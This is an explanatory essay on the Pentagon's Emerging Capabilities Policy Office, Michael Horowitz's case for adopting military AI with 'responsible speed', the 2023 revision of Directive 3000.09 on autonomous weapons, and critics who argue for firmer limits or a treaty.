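# "Responsible speed" in military AI: the approach of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

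## The office and the autonomous weapons rule it revised

In May 2022, Michael Horowitz used the phrase "responsible speed" to mean that the United States military should adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology faster than before, but without dropping safety, testing or compliance with the law of war. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had just become the first director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The phrase never became the title of an official doctrine, but the Pentagon already had an internal rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets but requires an extra review by top officials for many of them. Horowitz's office was responsible for rewriting it.

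### The office

Colin Kahl, then the under secretary of defense for policy, set up the office in 2022. Garamone (2022) reported for the department's own news service, in *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies*, that policy work sometimes lagged behind the Pentagon's research and purchasing arms, which had been trying to move faster. Kahl wanted to close that gap. The staff were to incorporate new technology into strategy, planning guidance and budgets, coordinate with allies on it, and consider how it might affect stability between rival powers. They also managed policy on weapons that need extra scrutiny before approval, which is why Horowitz handled the directive.

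The office's remit covered AI and autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy (such as lasers) and biotechnology. Horowitz testified about hypersonic weapons to a House subcommittee in March 2023, and *Hypersonic Weapons in the Context of the National Defense Strategy* (Horowitz, 2023) presented them as an addition to the existing mix of weapons. He reported to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities, inside Kahl's policy organisation. In its coverage of the symposium where he called for responsible speed, Inside Defense wrote that he wanted AI reflected in policy and not just in "the technical parts of the department".

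Those technical parts included another new body, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Horowitz explained how CDAO and the policy office divided their work in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CDAO worked to get AI into use across the department and coordinate what the separate services were doing. The policy office dealt with what the AI was for, whether it fitted the National Defense Strategy, and how it related to the work of the rest of the government. The two worked together on some issues, including autonomous weapons, where CDAO issues the guidance on testing AI in weapons and the under secretary for policy receives the requests to approve such weapons.

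In July 2023 the Pentagon merged the office with the Force Development Office, which led the policy side's part in the yearly budget process and in the Defense Planning Guidance, the classified instructions that guide what the services plan and pay for. Horowitz said at CSIS that the reason was that much of his office's work had come to focus on how the future force could absorb these technologies, a question tied to the budget. The merger gave the people writing AI policy a formal way to argue for money. *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a set of official slides by Aiyer, lists "recommending and securing resourcing adjustments" in the president's budget among the merged office's tasks, along with building ethical and responsible policies for new technology.

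Horowitz ran the merged office as a deputy assistant secretary of defense and also managed AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom. He left in August 2024, according to his CV (Horowitz, 2024), and returned to the University of Pennsylvania. The office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, lists his old post as vacant, with Jason Hamm acting. The page's mission list covers planning, budgets and requirements but has no item on policy for emerging technology.

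### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The directive binds the whole department, but it is not a law and does not ban any weapon. The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions or anything unarmed.

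Almost everything in the directive depends on who picks the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it; the directive calls this kind "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can do much of the rest alone, including tracking and ranking potential targets, timing the shot and homing in. Neither definition mentions AI, so a weapon that follows simple radar rules can be autonomous, and a missile that relies heavily on machine learning can be semi-autonomous.

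The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons used to be unclear because the 2012 version never explained what a "specific target group" was. The 2023 glossary defines the term to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after the column on a certain road has therefore selected the target, but if the operator sends it to look for any tank of that model, the weapon selects the target. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, considers this the most significant clarification in the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions now need updating again.

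Both sorts of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that human judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control or a person in the loop for each shot. A person can assess the situation, decide to launch, and then leave the weapon to operate by itself.

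The people who authorise or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law. Among other things, this law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Lawyers must also review each system before the department acquires it.

The rule's testing requirements cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Developers must verify the hardware and software, run realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the system contains AI, they must show that it is robust and that they can quickly reprogram it on new data. Later software changes require more testing. The weapon must also finish its attack within a period and an area that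 match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or go back to an operator. The glossary defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review unless an exemption applies. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before fielding (operational use).

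| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the system, its training and its doctrine bear this out |
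| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the system under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Risk | Design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Work at earlier stages does not require the review. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology, the stage of laboratory research and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The most advanced American autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage when he spoke.

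Four groups of weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary approval instead:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at "materiel" (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised systems that fire at materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
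- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against materiel.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), listed the officials with an "and", which suggested a joint request, and it did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the clause covers only the approvals and their checklist, and a different paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also does not cover the testing requirements.

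It is hard to establish how often the senior review has been used. In 2019, seven years after the rule took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. This could mean that no weapon had met the criteria or that the deputy secretary had granted waivers. A third possibility, based on Scharre's notes, is that the old purchasing process had no step at which anyone had to ask whether a weapon needed review.

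### What changed in January 2023

Horowitz called the new version "not a major policy change" in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. He said this was because the approval requirements had not changed, senior officials still made the decision, and the directive still did not prohibit any particular weapon. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway. Much of the rewriting was meant to clear up confusion. Horowitz later said at CSIS that outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement", while some people inside it believed the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether.

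Much of the new text is procedural. It includes a flowchart and a working group that assembles the paperwork and advises programmes but makes no decisions. Requests were to go to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, a post that the merger superseded within six months. Programme managers must now document any finding that a weapon is exempt. Weapons that use AI must follow the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020.

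Some edits change the substance of the rule, tightening it in places and loosening it in others. Scharre points out that the old text limited only the duration of an attack, while the new text also limits its area, and that a substantially modified weapon now needs fresh approval. Other edits loosen the rule. There is a new exemption for defending uncrewed craft, and a system protecting a base no longer has to be located on the base, where someone could walk over and switch it off. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

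Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the policy. That seems right for the core of the policy, but Horowitz's description fits the exemptions less well, since some weapons that needed three senior signatures in 2012 need none under the 2023 text.

### Two cases

In a hypothetical case, an operator flies an armed drone by radio towards enemy vehicles. If jamming cuts the link, software on board searches the area, picks a vehicle and attacks it. The war in Ukraine has shown that jamming is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy.

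This drone is semi-autonomous while its link holds, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. The drone plainly has one, because when jammed it selects and engages targets without further input. The exemptions for defence do not apply, both because the drone is attacking and because they require an operator who can stop the engagement, which nobody can do while the link is jammed. The drone also uses lethal force, so the exemption for non-lethal weapons does not apply. It therefore needs senior review twice, unless it receives a waiver or an earlier approval already covers it. Its designers would have to limit the search in time and area, and have the drone break off when it reaches either limit, because it could not receive new instructions.

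If the drone is instead designed to continue towards the vehicle its operator had already chosen when it loses its link, it counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from review, because this is terminal guidance onto a selected target. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to pick new targets when communications failed. The 2023 text dropped that requirement. A drone designed to pick new targets still goes to review, but only the general rules on testing and failure now cover one that does so by accident.

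A system that guards an air base against dozens of missiles arriving at once can be exempt from senior review, and Horowitz used nearly the same example at CSIS. To qualify, the base must have people on it, and the targets must be materiel, such as missiles. The defence must be local, against an attack that is time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences, and an operator must be able to intervene and halt the firing. A system that meets all these conditions can choose and shoot down missiles by itself, though it still needs testing and a legal review. The same launcher would need the three signatures if its job were to hunt enemy vehicles beyond the perimeter.

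The scope of the exemption for defending uncrewed craft is less clear, because it is not limited to local defence or to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that for a drone in enemy territory "almost any weapon could be construed as 'defending' the platform". The hypothetical drone would not qualify, because it seeks out vehicles that pose no threat to it. A drone might qualify if it fired only at vehicles it classed as threats and an operator was still connected to it.

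## Horowitz's case for adopting AI quickly and safely

Horowitz called for "responsible speed" on 17 May 2022, about a month into the job, at Nexus 22, a Washington symposium hosted by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, and Applied Intuition, a technology start-up from the San Francisco Bay Area. A common complaint that day was that the Pentagon moved too slowly. Marine, Steel and Trotti (2022), in *Nexus 22 in review*, endorsed his phrase but added that the department could learn from Silicon Valley's mantra, "Move fast. Break things".

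Inside Defense quoted Horowitz as saying that everybody wanted the department to go faster "and that's right", but that responsibility mattered too, particularly "the need for sufficient safety and testing of systems" in AI. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022), he saw the challenge of the next decade as keeping the strong parts of Directive 3000.09 and related policies while speeding up adoption. He also wanted officials to consider ethics and strategic stability, meaning whether new technology makes war between major powers more likely. Breaking Defense's *‘Responsible speed’* reported him as saying that this would reflect American values and make the country stronger, but "we just can't let that stop us from being faster."

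That last remark could mean that officials should work through the ethical questions while engineers build, or that they should think about ethics but proceed regardless of what they conclude. Horowitz's emphasis on testing favours the first reading. But in his reported remarks, he did not explain what should happen when a safety problem takes longer to fix than the schedule allows.

Horowitz's case for "responsible speed" consists of five claims that recur in his writing and interviews between 2010 and 2026. He did not set out this reasoning in one place.

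### Adoption matters more than invention

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a military needs the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to reorganise itself to use it. He calls this adoption capacity. Innovations differ in how much money and reorganisation they require, which affects which countries adopt them and who gains from them.

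He gave two historical examples in a late 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. The Prussians defeated France in 1870 with railways, rifles and the telegraph, none of which they had invented. The British invented the aircraft carrier but used it as a spotter for battleships. Inventing first brings the greatest advantage, he said, when a technology is expensive and has no civilian market, as with stealth aircraft. AI differs because commercial companies develop it and rival militaries can draw on much of the same technology.

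Horowitz therefore worries more about the American government than about American laboratories. After leaving office, he told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that American companies might lead in breakthroughs while the government lagged in using them, and that China might make those breakthroughs later but adopt them faster. In January 2024, he had said at CSIS that the Pentagon's adoption capacity was improving, citing more spending on experiments and the creation of CDAO. In late 2025, he gave the department's progress "a C+ to B-".

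The history supports adopting technology well at least as much as adopting it early. Britain had aircraft carriers before its rivals but misjudged what they were for. Horowitz also expects AI competition to be "a marathon rather than a sprint", in which a country that falls behind can catch up, so a few extra months of testing should rarely be decisive. His argument for speed is stronger for the causes of delay he named to Schneider: old bureaucracy, the budgeting system and relations with Congress. The Pentagon could reduce all of these delays without testing weapons any less.

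### An unsafe weapon is a useless one

At CSIS, Horowitz said a weapon that "isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work". Commanders will not rely on a weapon they do not trust, so the department has its own reasons to test thoroughly, and "nobody wants their weapon systems to work more than the Department of Defense". If he is right, safety is part of military effectiveness and does not compete with it.

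The idea predates the office. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) described the view that militaries were unlikely to deploy unpredictable weapons that would perform worse than the ones they had. He put it more strongly in March 2026, telling Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well". Commanders and operators have a strong incentive to make sure such weapons work, because the people using them may die if they fail.

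This incentive works well for failures that hurt the user, such as a drone bombing its own army's base. But even here it has limits. An American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and Horowitz notes in the 2016 essay that nobody was held personally accountable.

This argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as one of Horowitz's own examples shows. The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that loiters over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys it. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that it would do so whether the radar was on a military base or on top of a school, but that its simple algorithm did not make it inherently unpredictable. The military that launched the Harpy may have legal, moral and political reasons to avoid killing the children in the school, but its desire for a reliable weapon does not give it another. More testing for reliability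 would not protect the children, because a Harpy that hits a radar on a school has worked as its designers intended.

The protection of bystanders therefore depends on the law and on whether the military obeys it. Horowitz said in the March 2026 interview that his reasoning applies if "you believe that the Pentagon will follow its own rules and the law". Schneider asked what good those rules were under a defense secretary who told commanders to kill everybody on a boat. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, and was not specific to autonomous weapons. That is a fair answer about autonomy, since a lawless military could misuse any weapon. But the Pentagon's desire for weapons that work is little reassurance to someone who doubts that it will obey the law.

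### Clear rules speed adoption

Horowitz bases his claim about rules on confusion inside the Pentagon, where some staff thought Directive 3000.09 banned autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the same problem before the directive was revised. If people avoid building something because they wrongly think it is forbidden, a clearer rule can speed them up without lowering any standard.

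More than two years after the revision, Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed three myths that he said were still holding back the adoption of autonomy "with responsible speed": that the directive prohibits autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop for each use of force, and that it restricts research and prototypes.

Horowitz considers the myth about the human in the loop perhaps the most harmful. In his example, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches a future air-to-air missile. The missile then searches for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz counts the decisions to authorise and launch as the human judgment that the directive requires. He wants officials to talk about human responsibility for using force instead of loops, because the term "loop" suggests constant supervision, which even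 many older guided weapons do not have.

It is unclear how much these myths delay adoption. In the article, Horowitz names no programme that stalled because its managers misread the directive. A manager who reads it correctly might still hesitate because of the senior review. At CSIS, Horowitz called the review "a huge bureaucratic lift" and cited it as proof of how seriously the Pentagon took the matter. In 2025 he described the reviews as a simple checklist that placed no undue burden on the services. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a short list of questions can take a lot of work to answer. Clearer wording would remove the fear of a ban but would not reduce that work.

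### The law of war covers every weapon

Horowitz said at CSIS that the American commitment to international humanitarian law was "ironclad" and applied to a weapon whether or not it was autonomous. When his host asked how he would react if Russia used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, he said any concern would probably be about Russia's conduct of the war rather than autonomy itself. The 2025 article uses the same reasoning to argue that the directive does not need to prohibit autonomous weapons as a class, because an autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review, as any other unlawful weapon would.

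Horowitz thinks some military uses of AI are much harder to justify than others. He wrote that it is easier to imagine proving that software can accurately target enemy ships or planes than individual people, and harder still to trust it to judge whether a person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it would face such varied situations. He leaves it to testing and review to draw these distinctions.

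On a treaty, his own statements are mostly doubts about whether one would work. The slides for a 2021 talk, Horowitz's *An Overview of Autonomy in Weapon Systems and International Negotiations* (2021), include one headed "Why Not Just Ban Killer Robots?" and another with three conditions under which international agreements work:

- the weapon has demonstrably caused harm;
- it has little or no military use for either large or small powers;
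- the agreement has a clear scope.

His alternative was confidence-building, a Cold War practice in which states set standards and promote safety as a basis for wider cooperation. He also told The Economist that arms control for autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify" by traditional methods, according to Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

In office he was more guarded. Discussing the directive in May 2022 for Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, he avoided commenting directly on the concerns of campaigners for a ban. A State Department spokesman gave the official refusal quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), saying it was too early to negotiate a binding agreement. In February 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and his former student, warned in *Military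 AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that UN talks on binding rules risked losing touch with "on-the-ground realities". They preferred measures that would reduce risk without stopping states from using the technology.

The law of war covers every weapon, but a ban may still be necessary. Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines by treaty, although the law of war already applied to mines. Horowitz's case against a ban depends much more on the three conditions from 2021. The requirement of demonstrated harm is hard to apply to a new weapon, because by the time the harm is clear, more militaries may depend on the weapon, which would make the condition about military use harder to meet.

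Horowitz has also changed his account of which autonomous weapons already exist. The 2021 slides state that lethal autonomous weapons "do not really exist now". In March 2026 he said that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, counting ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire automatically when too many missiles arrive at once. The change is partly one of emphasis, because the 2016 essay already treated such guns as an arguable exception. But it also changes the argument about a ban, which looks premature if the weapons do not exist. If they have protected ships for decades, the problem is instead that a broad ban would prohibit weapons that few people object to.

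### Published rules can spread

Horowitz told Breaking Defense in May 2022 that Directive 3000.09 had "set the standard essentially for the global dialogue" and was still one of the few publicly available national policies on autonomous weapons. According to Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, he told a panel in June 2023 that NATO's ethical principles for AI were very similar to the Pentagon's, and that this was no accident. He also contrasted the Pentagon's published policies with the secrecy of some competitors. The same thinking led to the Political Declaration, a non-binding statement of norms that he drafted. He told Krueger (2025), in *Rules of Engagement*, that the declaration drew partly on an article he had written with a former Penn undergraduate.

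He expects other states to follow such norms out of self-interest. At CSIS he argued that nobody wants military systems that behave unpredictably or make miscalculation more likely, so every country should be able to accept rules on testing and good management.

NATO is an easy test of this, because its members already share many values with the United States and train with its forces. Horowitz gave a reason to expect less elsewhere in the late 2025 interview, when he said that autocratic governments do not trust their own people and so have more incentive to use AI to cut humans out. The claim also depends on the United States continuing to set the example. By February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn were writing that the country was "stepping back from leadership" and urging middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the work.

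### His views since leaving office

Since returning to Penn, Horowitz has kept using the phrase "responsible speed" but has become more impatient with the pace of adoption. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO out of its senior leadership and into its research and engineering organisation. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) objected that this would treat AI as a research project when the need was to use it widely. Radha Plumb, who had run CDAO, was defending her old office. She and Horowitz blamed part of the delay on a "false dichotomy" between faster adoption and responsible use, and called on the department to "push the go button".

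Plumb and Horowitz give two main examples: AI could draft contracts in hours instead of weeks, and a programme to combine data for military headquarters produced a first working version in 18 months and reached global use six months later. The contracts example is convincing, since a mistake in a draft contract is usually easy to correct. The headquarters software is closer to combat, and they cite its accuracy and transparency as reasons to trust it. Neither example is an autonomous weapon, where a mistake can kill someone before anyone can correct it.

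In the late 2025 interview, Horowitz said that the acceptable risk should depend partly on price. Expensive bombers and submarines have to work, because the military keeps them for decades. With cheap systems it can "take more risk in developing and fielding them", because it will replace them soon. This reasoning fits the risk of a wasted purchase better than the risk to civilians, because a cheap drone that picks the wrong target can still kill people, and cheap drones are meant to be bought by the thousands.

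His main worry has meanwhile shifted from AI in weapons to AI in headquarters. He told Schneider in March 2026 that he was more concerned about automation bias, or trusting an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, among senior leaders who use AI to plan operations. The training, procedures and incentives that keep soldiers careful "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", he said. This narrows his claim that the military's own interest will keep AI safe, because the leaders with the most power over its use may feel that interest less than soldiers do.

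### When speed and safety conflict

For weapons that need senior review, Directive 3000.09 settles the conflict between speed and safety by requiring approval or an urgent waiver before the military can field the weapon. As a standard for that decision, Horowitz said in March 2026 that an autonomous weapon is ready when it is "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". Two months later, in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that people should ask what was doing the job before and how good it was. He does not expect perfection, and the 2025 article says that "some degree of accidents are inevitable".

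In at least one case he has used this standard to argue against rapid adoption. He agreed with the AI company Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, that large language models were not ready for autonomous weapons, and he doubted that such a weapon would pass the department's own review. He added that it was hard to work out how to test these models for such dangerous uses. This is a problem for the standard, because officials must test both a new weapon and an old one before they can compare them. Horowitz asked for "sufficient" testing in 2022, but that word could support either a commander who needs the weapon next month or an engineer who wants another year of trials.

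His view of how people learn to use technology makes haste look even riskier. In the Texas National Security Review interview, mainly about nuclear stability, he said responsible use is much harder early in a technology's life, when expertise is low. He described a study he published with Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. A military that adopts AI quickly could have many users in that overconfident middle group. It could get them past that stage sooner by running more exercises and experiments before relying on the systems in combat.

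## The critics who wanted firmer limits, and those who wanted more speed

Horowitz defends Directive 3000.09 as a way to get reliable weapons to the military. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012, judged the directive by how well it restrains weapons. In its February 2023 review, the group credited the Pentagon with some useful new design limits but found the policy inadequate. It made its recommendations jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

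### The waiver

Human Rights Watch counted the waiver of senior review among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver lets officials skip the review when there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely in wartime, when an independent review would be most valuable.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old directive. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that staff were constantly discussing which weapons the directive covered, but said he could not comment on individual systems. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

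The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* acknowledged that a weapon with a waiver must still meet other requirements, including testing. Horowitz did not mention the waiver in his 2025 defence of the directive, and neither he nor the department seems to have replied publicly to this objection. He did defend the permanent exemptions, such as the one for base defence, because he thinks ordinary reviews already make those weapons safe enough.

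That defence leaves open what the senior review adds. Horowitz said the review reminds leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows", and can make troops more willing to trust those weapons. By this account, the review serves at least as much to build confidence in a weapon as to stop it.

### "Appropriate" human judgment

Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 version also dropped several references to "control", a word the United States had repeatedly opposed in international talks. The Pentagon official explained that people had asked what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". The department kept "appropriate", although people could ask the same kind of question about that word.

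Horowitz has answered this objection more fully than any other. In the 2025 article, he described appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, which ensures accountability and legal compliance. He rejected the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" because he thinks it implies too much supervision, which is also why he dislikes talk of loops.

In one of his examples, a commander sends a future autonomous aircraft into a war zone to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft finds them and launches missiles, and the commander's decision to authorise the mission counts as the human judgment. One decision could therefore cover many attacks, and his definition doesn't specify a limit.

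The campaigners' phrase has a similar problem. Lushenko, an expert interviewed in Small Wars Journal (2026), considered both phrases open to interpretation. Replacing one with the other would not settle how much a single order may cover.

Human Rights Watch also noted a smaller change, to the definition of "unintended engagement", that could affect bystanders. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not intended to target, while the 2023 definition refers to force "against" such people or objects. The new wording probably excludes damage to a water supply next to a target that was hit as intended, which the old wording appears to cover.

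The Pentagon official said the department had meant to broaden the definition. In one respect it did, because a shot at the wrong target now counts even if it damages nothing. But the new wording does seem to leave out harm around a correct target, as Human Rights Watch says, though the law of war still limits that harm.

### A policy the Pentagon can rewrite

The directive does not bind the police, the border agencies or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Human Rights Watch wanted national rules covering the whole government. Horowitz's office could not have fixed this by redrafting the directive, because the Pentagon has no authority over those agencies.

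Even within the Pentagon, the policy is easy to change. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the new text uses "will" where the old one used "shall", which usually signals a legal obligation. The official attributed the change to the department's style guide, which does bar the word "shall". That explanation is convincing, but the department could rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Horowitz conceded in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace it.

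Horowitz gave a better reply in March 2026, when Schneider asked what else kept humans involved in decisions to use force. He said the directive governs how the military develops and fields weapons, while separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, governs whether a person makes a real decision to attack. Human responsibility would therefore remain if the department cancelled the directive.

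This addresses the fear that one new memo could legally let machines make such decisions, but it does not protect the senior review, which exists only because of the directive. It also makes the directive less important as a safeguard, which partly supports the critics who want something stronger.

### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch wanted a binding treaty with these elements:

- a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
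- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

It counted more than 70 countries that considered a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, but the idea won little support.

The directive's glossary says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replied that for some weapons, never engaging targets may be the right policy. Better test results would not change its position on autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz disagrees, and told Schneider that the ethical arguments are "not that persuasive" if an autonomous weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old soldier and a human is still accountable for using it.

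His objection that a ban could cover weapons few people oppose is weaker against a narrow ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Top myths and facts on human control of autonomous weapons* argues that requiring human control over lethal weapons would not outlaw missile defence, because it targets missiles rather than people, or today's drones, because they already keep a human in the loop.

The line between people and equipment is less clear on a battlefield. Kallenborn gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. Under the 2023 directive, he said, it could fight enemy tanks without senior approval as long as it did not target humans. But tanks usually have crews, so a treaty would need to specify whether an attack on a tank is an attack on people.

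Horowitz's doubts about verification are a harder problem for the campaigners. New software might turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Human Rights Watch did not address this in its review. Still, a ban on weapons that attack individual people would prohibit some of the weapons Horowitz is least inclined to defend. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argues in Brookings' *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield* that debating "ban or no ban" is less productive than discussing what a ban would contain.

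### Responsible adoption and the arms race

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revised directive was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light" by telling them which criteria they had to satisfy. Human Rights Watch cited him when it warned that more detailed procedures could accelerate the development of autonomous weapons. Horowitz would probably agree with the prediction, since he wants clear rules partly because they speed adoption, but he and the critics disagree about whether faster adoption is good.

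Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to curb proliferation. The directive permits sales and transfers of the weapons abroad under existing export procedures. Human Rights Watch noted that the United States no longer has exclusive control of them once they leave the country.

William Hartung, a longtime critic of Pentagon spending, made a broader argument in a Common Dreams article about Silicon Valley arms companies and Replicator, the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The article did not mention Horowitz. Hartung fears that Americans will put so much faith in new technology that they believe they can beat China, a nuclear power, making war more likely. He also expects militaries to be more tempted to leave humans out as they shorten the time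 between finding a target and destroying it.

Careful testing would not remove the danger of overconfidence, and might increase it if the weapons performed well. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that the ethical debate centres on keeping humans in the loop. But a government could have a person approve every strike and still be more willing to go to war because fewer of its own soldiers would die.

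Hartung's history also challenges Horowitz's claim that the military's desire for working weapons will keep them safe. He lists failed "miracle weapons" that the Pentagon presumably wanted to work, including the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's missile shield. In his most recent example, Ukrainian forces found small American drones "glitchy and expensive" and bought Chinese ones instead. This fits Horowitz's claim better, because the soldiers who depended on the drones rejected them for their faults.

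Horowitz does not seem to have answered Klare or Hartung directly. The department defended Replicator as a deterrent. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said she wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day". Replicator could deter an attack and still contribute to the arms race its critics warned of, since China could hold off while building more autonomous weapons of its own.

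### Limits set by Congress

In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. She wanted Congress to put robust limits in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, for fiscal year 2027 to ensure that the Pentagon upheld safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it developed military AI. Unlike a directive, a statute would bind the next defense secretary until Congress changed it.

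Others had already made similar proposals that year. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the armed services committees, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to guarantee that service members have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill with much the same purpose, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

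A statute could be as vague as the directive. A Senate committee's draft, for example, repeated the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tsotniashvili, another expert interviewed in Small Wars Journal, said putting the directive into law was necessary but insufficient, because human oversight could still be "ceremonial". Some arms control experts also worried about workarounds in two earlier Senate bills, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*.

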